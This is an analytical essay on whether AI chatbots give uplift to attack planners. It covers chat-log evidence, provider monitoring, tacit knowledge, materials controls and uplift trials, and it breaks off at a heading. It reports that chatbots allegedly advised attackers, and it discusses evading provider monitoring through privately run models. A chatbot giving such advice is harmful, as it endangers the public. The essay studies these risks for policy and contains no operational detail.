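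In the Florida State University case, the chat record became important only after the attack, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six on campus in April 2025. A year later, Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reported that prosecutors had reviewed the suspect's ChatGPT logs and that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said the logs showed the suspect asking for advice on the attack.

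Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI itself bears responsibility. *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (Law360, 2026) reports that the state subpoenaed the company about its policies on users who threaten to harm themselves or others. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked a judge in September to halt the development of new models until the company adds safety measures.

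The logs are evidence that the suspect sought help, but not of what he would have done without it. Uthmeier's description of them comes from an initial review by prosecutors who are building a case. Still, the logs existed and investigators obtained them, which matters for anyone planning an attack.

Governments are asking for such records more often. OpenAI received 309 requests for user data in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026. Requests for the content of conversations nearly doubled, from 75 to 146. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. These figures cover all kinds of investigation, and some of the growth may reflect increasing use of ChatGPT.

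### Invisible before the attack, visible afterwards

Michael Varga, a counterterrorism trainer at the US Department of Homeland Security, argues that the authorities are missing most of this activity. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026), an article for the research network GNET (Global Network on Extremism and Technology), examines five cases from 2025 and 2026: the bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs; a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland; a knife attack on police in Tira, Israel; and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Varga concludes that "in nearly every instance" existing counterterrorism monitoring could not detect the AI involvement. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he has developed a product that monitors people's conversations with AI.

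Varga's claim about what the authorities could see in advance is plausible, since police and intelligence agencies do not routinely read private chats. But the use of AI did not stay hidden. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that investigators in Las Vegas recovered the bomber's chat logs, and Varga himself reports that the Finnish attacker used ChatGPT over six months of preparation.

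The choice of cases also favours Varga's conclusion. All five people carried out or attempted an attack, so the list leaves out anyone whom a provider reported in time. The referrals in Florida and Brazil show that such people exist, even if neither man was accused of terrorism. Before chatbots, the authorities could not see most private reading either. To show that chatbots have made planners less visible, Varga would need to compare plots that involved chatbots with similar plots that did not.

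He goes too far in arguing that no mechanism existed to carry the warning about the Tumbler Ridge attacker to the authorities. OpenAI could have contacted the Canadian police, and it considered doing so but decided against it. The company had no obligation to report, and its decision was not subject to an outside check. Varga's proposal for formal referral procedures, with defined thresholds and decisions that others can audit, would address that.

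### Why planners still talk to other people

Many planners give themselves away by talking about their beliefs, and using a chatbot does not prevent this. Someone who no longer needs to ask a friend for technical advice may still want approval, company or an audience. The Florida analyst confided in ChatGPT while also sending harassing messages to the woman he was threatening. The Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox and joined online discussions of gun videos, according to The Decoder.

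Varga suggests this could change if a chatbot that agrees with its user and appears to sympathise becomes the confidant, because friends and relatives would then hear less and have fewer chances to object. He cites the man who attacked Windsor Castle in 2021, who exchanged roughly 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot that he treated as a partner. One Tumbler Ridge complaint similarly alleges that ChatGPT was a "trusted confidante".

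If people tell a chatbot things they would once have told a friend, the warning reaches a company that might flag it instead of someone who might recognise it. If they tell both, the authorities have an extra chance to find out. The published cases include clear examples of people doing both, but we can't tell from them how common either pattern is, because someone who confided only in a chatbot and never attacked would be unlikely to appear in them. Researchers could test whether chatbots replace friends as confidants by comparing how much planners with and without heavy chatbot use told people around them. Varga notes that most of the evidence so far is case studies written after attacks.

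### Models without a provider watching

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately avoids the risk of being exposed by either a human adviser or a monitored chatbot. In the invented example above, this risk would fall to zero for everyone.

The rest of the plot would be as visible as before. Relatives could still notice a change in behaviour, and an accomplice could still turn out to be an informant. Investigators would still have other evidence after an attack. In Tumbler Ridge, police were examining electronic devices, social media and other online activity, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

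The attackers in Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Tumbler Ridge all used ChatGPT, although open-weight models were already available. Perhaps they chose what was familiar, or didn't think about monitoring. Cases involving a hosted chatbot are also easier to discover, so the known cases probably understate the use of privately run models.

Under stricter reporting, the more careful planners may move to private models as they learn that providers contact the police, leaving providers to catch mainly the careless. APPSO is also concerned that people who need help may stop talking openly about violent thoughts if they fear being reported. Monitoring would still have some use, since many of the plotters in the datasets were careless. But the share of planners that providers catch could fall even as their detection systems improve.

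### Whether faster planning leaves less time to catch a plot

Private reading seldom gave plots away. Chatbots can shorten this research, as the GAO's covert tests suggested, which might leave the authorities less time to discover a plot. But the planner would have done little that others would notice during the weeks saved.

In another invented example, a plot takes twenty weeks of research, with a 0.5% chance of discovery each week, followed by four weeks of practical preparation, with a 10% chance each week. The plot has a 59% chance of going undetected. If a chatbot cuts the research to five weeks, that chance rises only to 64%, because most of the risk comes during the practical preparation.

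The result changes if the planner shares extremist views with family and friends during the research, because they get a new chance to worry every week even if the research itself is private. If the weekly risk of detection during research is 3%, cutting the research from twenty weeks to five raises the chance of going undetected from 36% to 56%. Speed also matters after someone has alerted the police, because they need time to investigate. The FBI watched the New Jersey group for 15 months before making arrests.

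Provider monitoring has the opposite effect because it makes private research riskier. If it raised the weekly risk of detection from 0.5% to 3%, a planner who spent five weeks with a chatbot would have a 56% chance of going undetected, compared with 59% for one who spent twenty weeks reading unmonitored. A planner using a privately run model would keep the full benefit of the time saved.

A chatbot might also shorten the period before any planning begins. Klein told DW that it can shorten the path to violence by validating grievances, which would give families less time to notice a change. She also said there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. The best-documented cases took months. The Finnish attacker prepared for about six months, and about eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Both might have taken longer without a chatbot,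 but at Tumbler Ridge there was ample time for a warning to reach the police.

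## Skill: what written instructions leave out

A planner who avoids detection still needs the skill to carry out the plan. Written instructions have been easy to find for some time. Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, found a vast amount of training material on jihadist websites. A chatbot that only repeated this material would add little, because planners can already read it. Sociologists who studied scientists, and researchers who interviewed militants, both concluded that instructions leave out much of what a person needs. How much a chatbot helps with skill therefore depends on whether it can supply what the instructions leave out.

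### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and a stranger can follow. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing something or learning from someone who can already do it. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and children learn to ride by practicing rather than by reading instructions.

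Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. Polanyi argued that science depends on traditions, learned practices and unstated standards as well as on explicit methods, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on how the idea applies to biological weapons. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A chatbot might be able to put into words a skill that nobody has yet described, but improving the chatbot won't help if the skill can't be described.

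The classic study of the problem is about lasers. In 1970 a Canadian laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, and other physicists tried to build their own. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory. Many failed after the first visit and had to go back. Yet the laser was not especially hard to make, and someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days.

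Collins's interviews point to several reasons why the articles weren't enough, and only some involve knowledge that can't be written down. Some scientists held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always includes enough to prove the work was done but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. In other cases, the builders didn't know what made their own lasers work. One experienced physicist realised that another laboratory's success depended on a property of one component, which everyone had thought was insignificant.

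Written information could also mislead. One laboratory received equations for the shape of a metal part and the impression that it had to be made very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the part roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of banister rail, both with complete success. The first laboratory needed only one short sentence telling it that a rough shape was good enough. Collins estimates that talking to each other could have saved about six months and £2,000.

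He did not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. Two other laboratories had been only about six months behind the Canadians with one version of the device, so a capable team could develop one independently.

### Weapons programmes that had the documents

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. In 1945 a physicist on the American project gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain's attempt to copy the design also took longer than the original project, although several of the British scientists had worked on that project. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that much of the Soviet effort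 went into producing the nuclear material in a war-devastated country. The delay is therefore only a rough measure of how much the documents left out.

Interviews with American nuclear weapons designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) provide more direct evidence. By the 1990s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, which recorded more of the subject explicitly than ever before. The designers insisted that human judgement was still necessary, and only a few dozen people in the country had full experience. The paper concludes that if these people retired without training successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapon. It does not rule out that someone with lower standards could build one sooner.

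Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, she argues that lack of specialised expertise is the greatest obstacle to such weapons and that programmes rarely achieved what their funders expected, however much they spent. She gave examples in an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. One Soviet facility recruited leading civilian specialists and had experienced weapons scientists train them, but its staff still spent about five years learning. American scientists, who started without such teachers, told her they needed about two decades. Experience with one kind of organism also transferred poorly to another, so programmes that switched organisms lost much of what they had learned.

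These state programmes worked to military requirements with equipment from several decades ago, so their timetables don't predict how long a small group would take today. They are better evidence that scientific education is different from weapons expertise, since the recruits had plenty of scientific education.

When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, he first said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages one by one. At each he thought of something else that people would need to know, until he concluded that it wasn't so simple. Former American scientists reacted in the same way. People with tacit knowledge often don't realise they have it, so they may underestimate how hard a task is for others. This is a reason to be cautious about the expert estimates used in the chain model, particularly when researchers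 ask for one overall probability rather than a judgement on each step.

### Techne and metis

Michael Kenney, a political scientist then at Pennsylvania State University, brought the distinction into terrorism research using two Greek words. Techne is technical knowledge that is the same everywhere and that people can set out in small, logical steps. Metis is practical cunning that people develop by doing something in a particular place. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), Kenney argues that the internet spreads techne well but is not particularly useful for spreading metis, and that this may explain why al-Qaeda had made so little use of it for training.

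For his research, he spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials. His article for the National Institute of Justice, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), gives examples of educated or battle-hardened people who lacked the skills they needed. The doctors behind the failed attacks in London and Glasgow in 2007 were less capable attackers than the petty criminals who had bombed London two years before. Two veteran fighters whom al-Qaeda had chosen as pilots for the September 11 attacks struggled to rent an apartment and learn English in California. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years.

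People usually gain metis by practising, but Kenney points out that the authorities can notice them doing it. Militants who practise less to stay hidden end up less skilled, and their mistakes can then expose them anyway. This is the link between skill and secrecy that CSIS described. Reading avoids this problem because it is private, but it builds only techne.

A lack of metis, or practical skill, did not reliably prevent attacks. The bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 were among the most devastating attacks after those of September 11. *How Terrorists Learn* (National Institute of Justice, 2009) reports that Kenney found both full of basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness". Evidently, attackers with limited competence can still kill many people when nobody acts on their errors.

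### Whether training camps made a difference

Training camps offered practice supervised by someone experienced, which manuals could not. If that mattered, plots with camp-trained members should have got further. *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010* (Jordan, 2012) covers 85 plots and attacks collected from media reports. In 29 of them, at least one member had spent time at a camp or with insurgents abroad, and in the other 56 there was no evidence of this. The authorities stopped 63, 19 failed at or near the attempt, and three succeeded.

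Jordan compared outcomes by the plotters' ties to a larger organisation, not by whether they had training. These ties are a rough stand-in for training because organisations often provided it. The numbers in the table are calculated from his percentages.

| Who was behind the plot | Plots | Stopped by the authorities | Failed at or near the attempt | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell with links to an organisation | 41 | 34 | 5 | 2 |
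| Independent cell | 29 | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Lone attacker | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Lone attackers were much more likely than groups to get as far as an attempt, as in the datasets on secrecy, but none of their nine attempts succeeded, compared with three of the 13 attempts by groups. Jordan suggests that lone attackers are harder to detect but lack professionalism and expert support. If so, they would gain the most from a chatbot that could act as the expert.

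These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 22 attempts, there would be a 19% chance that lone attackers had none of them. One Italian man made four of the lone attackers' nine failed attempts. Links to an organisation can also bring money, materials and encouragement as well as skill, so even a clear difference would not show that training was the cause.

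The successful attacks don't settle the matter either. Two of the London bombers had trained in Pakistan. Jordan's list records no camp training for the Madrid cell. According to Kenney, its members drew on their long residence in Spain and their experience as drug traffickers. Jordan still considers people who have returned from the camps a much greater threat than online instructions. This is plausible and fits Kenney's argument, but Jordan's data don't test it.

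### Aum Shinrikyo

Unlike most plotters, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work. In 1995 its members killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000 in a chemical attack in Tokyo. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the history of the cult's biological and chemical programmes from interviews and letters with former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project.

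The programmes produced poor results for what the group put into them. Fox News, in *Terror cult's persistence key to WMD attack*, says the study describes often bumbling efforts that eventually led to a deadly attack because the group persisted. Danzig and his co-authors reason that terrorists need time and will use it for trial and error, which carries risks. Even a rich organisation with scientists could not go straight from knowledge to a working weapon.

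People who worry about chatbots and people who don't can both cite this history. The cult's money and education did not make it competent, which suggests that better information alone would not have either. But it did eventually kill people, and the study's conclusion, as CNAS (2011) presented it, was that the world is playing "Russian roulette" with such groups, most of which prove harmless.

The case also suggests that a chatbot could help a group without teaching anyone a complete skill, by reducing the number of failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt at a difficult task has a 10% chance of working and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to arrest. A group that keeps trying until it succeeds or is arrested will succeed 53% of the time. Advice that doubles each attempt's chance of working raises that to 71%. If half of all failures lead to arrest, the same advice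 raises the group's chance of success from 18% to 33%.

A persistent group whose failures go unnoticed will probably succeed even without advice, so advice mostly saves it time. If its failures attract attention, its chance of success is much smaller, but advice raises that chance by a larger proportion. Few groups are as persistent as Aum Shinrikyo, though, and advice could keep a less persistent group from giving up after one or two failures.

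### From manuals to conversation

Most of this research compares people who had written instructions with people who had a teacher or experience. People who use a chatbot don't fully belong to either group. The chatbot has never done the task and physically cannot, but a user can ask it what an instruction means, describe what went wrong, send it a photograph and ask what to try next.

Stenersen's 2008 study described the internet as a "resource bank" that sympathisers used by themselves, rather than a virtual training camp. Her later paper, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, distinguishes self-study from learning through interaction with other jihadists online. Self-study was more common, but she thought interaction was potentially powerful and that jihadists had not fully exploited it. Interaction required an expert willing and able to teach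 strangers without getting caught. A chatbot, if it answers, replaces that expert for anything that can be taught in conversation.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, makes the strongest case that safety assessments are falsely reassuring when they assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. It proposes breaking this knowledge into separate capabilities, many of which can be described in words, and testing whether a model can give guidance on each.

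Brent and McKelvey conclude that AI models from 2024 could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They have two main pieces of evidence. One is the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no scientific training but taught himself, largely from online sources, to do demanding technical work for a bombing. The other is a set of conversations with three 2024 models, in which they judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a difficult laboratory procedure. They also conclude that developers need tests closer to what success in the real world requires.

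The Norwegian case is good evidence that someone can learn such work without a teacher, but weaker evidence that the necessary skill can be put into words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, the Norwegian's own notes show that he had to do more than follow instructions. He chose between alternatives, worked around practical constraints and repeatedly dealt with unexpected problems. He seems to have slowly acquired tacit knowledge by himself rather than managed without it.

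He is also a single case, and the researchers know about him because he succeeded. Nobody knows how many people with similar plans and the same websites gave up. He succeeded before chatbots existed, so what was already available was enough for somebody that persistent. If chatbots give anyone a larger uplift, it would be people who would otherwise have stopped at the first few problems.

Brent and McKelvey argue that his work was more complex than the laboratory procedures for handling animal viruses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research gives reason to doubt that the two are comparable. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and small differences in conditions or handling can change the result, so a person who can manage a long chemical procedure may still fail at a biological one whose written steps are fewer and look easier.

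The conversations with the models show only what a model can explain. An expert can recognise a correct explanation without knowing whether a novice could act on it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* asks whether AI lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy". Nobody can answer that by reading a conversation, so researchers have since put novices in laboratories, some with a chatbot and some without.

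*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review published before Brent and McKelvey's paper, was more sceptical about the whole field. It found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency, and it concluded that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. Brent and McKelvey partly agree, since they also hold that researchers had not been measuring the right thing, but they differ from the review on what to assume until better tests exist. Both papers assessed models that are now about two years old, and newer models can explain and diagnose more.

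Part of the dispute comes from the definition of tacit knowledge. In RAND's paper, knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone can express it in words. By that definition, every good explanation from a chatbot reduces the amount of tacit knowledge, so the barrier seems to disappear even though what remains may still be enough to make a novice fail. A more useful question is which parts of a skill a person can learn from conversation.

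### What conversation can and cannot convey

Vocabulary is probably the easiest part of a skill for a chatbot to supply. Beginners often can't find an answer because they don't know the word for what they see. Collins compares learning science to learning a language or culture (*Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Physics Today, 2021). Some of the physicists he studied went home from a working laser without crucial details because they hadn't known what to ask. A chatbot can turn a vague description into the right term and raise points the user hasn't thought of. Unlike the rival laboratories, it has no professional reason to withhold information, although its safeguards may stop it from answering.

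Conversation can also convey which steps come first, which can wait and which don't matter. Manuals give an order too, but they can't adjust it for a reader who has already made a mistake. The laboratory that struggled to make its metal part more precisely than necessary needed somebody to explain that the precision wasn't important. A chatbot could have done so if anyone had written this down. Otherwise, it might have confidently repeated the misleading equations.

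A chatbot differs most from a manual in diagnosis, because it can work backwards from a bad result to likely causes. Its accuracy depends on what the user reports. A photograph can show some of what an expert would see, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes scientists who judge by sight and other senses whether cells look "happy" and can't explain what they mean. Nobody may think to measure some conditions that affect the result, such as the air in the room. An expert at the bench might notice them, but a beginner may not think to mention them to the chatbot.

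Some of what Kenney calls metis is also explicit knowledge that used to be hard to get from a distance. The two fighters in California needed local people to help them with English and with renting an apartment, and a chatbot can now translate a lease and explain it. Kenney was right about the internet of 2010, but some of what he classed as metis is now techne. Some fighters in armed groups have described using chatbots for practical advice, though researchers dispute how much these accounts prove.

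Dexterity is different because it takes practice. A good coach can shorten the process by spotting errors, and a chatbot may be able to do some of this. But the learner still needs time and materials to practise, and in Kenney's account practice is what exposes militants. Advice that makes practice more efficient would reduce that exposure without removing it.

Judgement under stress is even harder to pass on. RANE (2006), a private intelligence firm, describes a man who was on his way to bomb an American target in 1999 when a customs inspector approached him on a routine check. He panicked, although she had no idea what he was planning and took him for a drug smuggler. People doing something in secret tend to believe that anyone who looks at them knows about it. RANE argues that nobody can learn to control this fear just by reading, so a chatbot's explanation of it would not have solved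 the man's problem.

Trust within a team depends on what people know about each other. The Madrid bombers had connections from years of crime, while the Californian suspects arrested in 2025 let in an informant and an undercover agent. A chatbot cannot verify that a new recruit is who he claims to be.

A chatbot could, however, reduce the need for a team. The former Soviet scientist whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley questioned thought terrorists would need a group because no one person could have all the necessary expertise. If a chatbot provided some of that expertise, a plot might need fewer people, which would leave fewer who could give it away. The planner would have to do more of the practical work alone, with no experienced colleague to notice when the chatbot was wrong.

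## Materials and simple attacks: where information is not the obstacle

Better information does little for two kinds of planner. Some know what to do but lack the money, equipment or place to work that their plan requires, and a chatbot's explanation can't supply these. Others already know enough and need nothing that is hard to get.

### When the obstacle is physical

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026*, the EU police agency's annual survey of terrorism, describes a plot that stalled because the plotters could not get weapons. One of them, whom a German court sentenced in February 2025, had joined a branch of Islamic State and agreed to carry out an attack in Europe. He and another man travelled abroad to buy firearms and ammunition but failed to get any, and the attack never took place. They had the intent and an organisation behind them, and better instructions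 would not have supplied the weapons they lacked.

In the chain model, even perfect teaching adds little to such a plot. In the earlier invented example, it raised the chance of success from 1.8% to 9%. If the chance of getting the materials is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the same teaching raises the chance of success from 0.036% to 0.18%. The gain is fivefold either way, so a study that reported only the ratio would make the chatbot look equally dangerous in both cases. But across 1,000 plots, the teaching would add 72 successful attacks in the first case and one or two in the second.

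Information and materials partly overlap, however. Europol judges that wider access to both has made it easier for would-be attackers to explore new methods. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism agenda published in February, announced a proposed law on firearms offences that would cover spreading certain weapon blueprints as well as trafficking in weapons.

### Controls on explosives precursors

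Explosives precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can misuse to make explosives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) has governed their sale since February 2021. According to the European Commission's *Delegated acts of the Commission under Regulation 2019/1148* (2023), the regulation aims to limit the public's access to these chemicals and to ensure that businesses throughout the supply chain report suspicious transactions.

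A business or online marketplace may refuse a transaction it considers suspicious and must report it within 24 hours, even if the customer only tried to buy. According to a European Parliament summary, each member state has at least one contact point that takes these reports, and reports of significant thefts and disappearances, day and night.

The controls can therefore stop a plot by denying the planner the goods or by alerting the authorities. Knowing more about the task doesn't prevent either. If, hypothetically, a plan requires four purchases and each has a 20% chance of prompting a report, the chance that all four go unreported is 41%, however well the planner understands the instructions.

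There is little public evidence of how many plots these controls stop. An early Commission report on such restrictions, reproduced by EU Monitor, found it "still too early to draw conclusions" from the data on licences, suspicious transactions and enforcement. Datasets of foiled plots don't provide a clear answer either. START, for example, groups plots discovered while the plotters were acquiring materials with those discovered during training or planning, so its figures don't show how many were discovered through a seller's report.

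The controls may have their largest effect on people who give up when they can't get materials, but the datasets mostly miss these people. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing countries that introduced restrictions at different times, although bombings are so rare that only a large effect would show up.

The EU is revising the rules. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks the revision, lists a call for evidence in 2024, a public consultation from March to June 2025, and a new regulation still in preparation. In February 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it was reviewing the regulation and wrote that access to the means of attack "needs to be further restricted".

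### Screening of DNA orders

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening software checks whether an order matches sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. A chatbot can explain the biology to someone planning an attack, but a supplier that screens can still refuse the order.

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from the first government guidance in 2010 to an executive order that made screening a condition of research funding. The White House released a framework for this requirement in April 2024. Another executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's government web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis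 Screening*.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after its deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (2026), an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes how it works. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA must also block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

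The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Bills in both chambers of Congress would put screening requirements into law. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials had urged this in June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She argues that American requirements could spread screening further without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

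Hardly any biological plots are on record, so nobody can judge DNA screening by counting the ones it has stopped. NIST will instead test the screeners by trying to get dangerous orders past them. These tests can measure how often a screener misses such an order, but not how many people would have placed one without screening or whether they could have used what arrived. The case for screening therefore rests on the harm a single successful attack could do, and on the check still working when the customer has had excellent advice.

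### AI agents that can make purchases

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can search websites, fill in forms and, if its user allows it, place orders, which could save a planner time. But the chance of getting goods that anyone can buy is already close to 1, so by the 1/p rule an agent can barely increase it.

For controlled goods, the obstacle is usually something about the buyer, such as not having a licence or a legitimate reason to buy. An agent gives its user neither. Someone also has to pay, take delivery and have somewhere to work. The purchase leaves records with the seller and the bank, and if the agent runs on a company's computers, that company has one too.

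European officials have publicly treated AI as a source of instructions and propaganda more than as a means of buying materials. The European Commission says people are misusing generative AI to create instruction manuals for attacks. It also planned to explore ways to address the misuse of DNA synthesis and AI-enabled biotechnology. Europol reports that terrorists and violent extremists used AI in 2025 to make propaganda, recruit and do preliminary research for attacks, but it does not mention purchases. The duty to verify the customer under the new American policy presumably applies when software places the order, whether or not officials foresaw AI agents.

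None of this rules out a larger effect later, because agents that can shop reliably are new and court cases take years. Researchers could test for such an effect safely by asking volunteers to obtain harmless goods that require similar identity checks, with only half the volunteers using an agent. If the agent only made the shopping faster, the physical obstacle would remain.

### Attacks that need no expertise

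Many attackers avoid the problem of materials by using what they already have or can easily get. Europol reports that most attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells, who often used simple methods. Member states reported 45 attacks that year, including foiled and failed ones.

| Broad type of attack | Attacks in the EU, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing | 15 | 33% |
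| Bombing | 11 | 24% |
| Arson | 7 | 16% |
| Shooting | 5 | 11% |
| Damage to property | 2 | 4% |
| Vehicle ramming | 1 | 2% |
| Not specified | 4 | 9% |

The mix changes from year to year. In 2024, arson was the most common type of attack, accounting for 22 of 58 (38%), according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*, a summary of the previous report. Left-wing and anarchist attackers used fire most often that year, so the shares depend partly on which movements are active.

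They may also differ in North America, where weapons laws are different. But the attackers at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge used guns, and neither needed scientific knowledge or a laboratory.

Europol's figures give a rough value for p, the chance of passing a stage. Of the 45 attacks, the authorities foiled 20, the attackers completed 22, and three failed. If all three failures were due to lack of skill, p was 22/25, or 88%, for attackers who got as far as an attempt. Perfect skill could then have raised the number of completed attacks from 22 to at most 25, a factor of 1/0.88, or 1.14. By comparison, if the authorities had foiled nothing and those 20 plots had gone as well as the rest, attackers would have completed about 40.

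Jihadist attacks leave even less room for improvement, because attackers completed all nine that the authorities did not foil. Nine attacks is a small sample, so the true completion rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. Even at that rate, perfect skill would multiply completed attacks by at most 1.4, compared with five for the novice in the invented example.

These limits apply only to people who reached an attempt. Some of the 20 foiled plots may have involved people who lacked skills they would have needed later. A completed attack also didn't necessarily do all the harm the attacker wanted. The 22 completed attacks killed six people. Eleven of these attacks were left-wing or anarchist attacks, mainly on buildings and vehicles, with no reported victims.

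### Whether chatbots move people to more harmful attacks

The 1/p limit applies only if the planner keeps the same plan. The low limit for a simple attack would not cap the added harm if a chatbot encouraged the planner to try something more harmful instead.

How likely this is depends on why attacks are simple now. Europol suggests that attackers may lack experience, or a network that could give them resources and guidance. A chatbot can supply some of the guidance, so people held back by a lack of it might change their plans. But Europol also observes that terrorists don't always seek many casualties, because their aim is often to spread fear. Someone who thinks a simple attack is enough, or who acts on impulse, has little reason to ask for a harder plan. CSIS observes that terrorist groups prefer methods they know to be reliable, which also suggests that they would have little reason to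 ask for one.

Switching from a simple plan to a harder one would not always increase the expected harm to the public. Suppose the simple plan has a 60% chance of success and would do one unit of harm, while the harder one would do ten. The simple plan's expected harm is 0.6 units, so the harder plan is worse on average only if its chance of success is above 6%. If a chatbot raises that chance from 2% to 5%, switching lowers the expected harm to 0.5 units, but if it raises the chance to 10%, switching increases the expected harm to 1 unit. Governments may still fear the switch at 5%, because they care about the worst outcome as well as the average.

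Plans that are harder to carry out also give the authorities more to find. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives for an attack on a public figure. Europol reports that their internet searches for instructions led to their detection. A privately run chatbot might have hidden their questions, but not the rest of their preparations.

To detect a shift toward more demanding plans, researchers would have to study plots as well as completed attacks, since people who attempt something beyond their abilities will mostly fail or get caught. They would need to find that chatbot users chose more demanding plans than similar plotters who didn't use one. Chat logs could strengthen the case if they recorded a planner abandoning a simple idea after receiving advice. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as training by an armed group, new propaganda or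 cheaper equipment.

European figures show no clear shift so far. Attackers used improvised explosive devices in 10 of the 58 attacks in 2024 (17%), and 11 of the 45 attacks in 2025 were bombings (24%). The two categories don't match exactly, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The total number of attacks fell from 120 in 2023 to 45 in 2025, while arrests rose from 426 to 486. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". But most of those reports came out in 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

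Europol is more worried about the trend, and judges that modern technology continues to lower the barriers to sophisticated attacks, even for people acting alone. Its annual totals are too small to confirm or refute this quickly. If demanding plots made up 20% of the total one year, the share would have to rise to nearly 40% the next before a standard statistical test could tell the change from chance. Investigators could find out sooner by recording what each plotter first intended to do, what they later planned, and what advice they received in between.

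## Trials with written tasks: what planning experiments measure

Counts of real attacks change too slowly to show what a chatbot adds, so researchers have turned to experiments. Most of these ask volunteers to write a plan or answer difficult questions, which is cheaper and safer than having them carry anything out. Two trials published in early 2024 found no clear benefit from a chatbot. Later trials, with better models, found large gains on written biology tasks. But the trials differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the change in results comes from the models. A plan can also score well on paper and still fail if someone tried to carry it out.

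### How researchers build a trial

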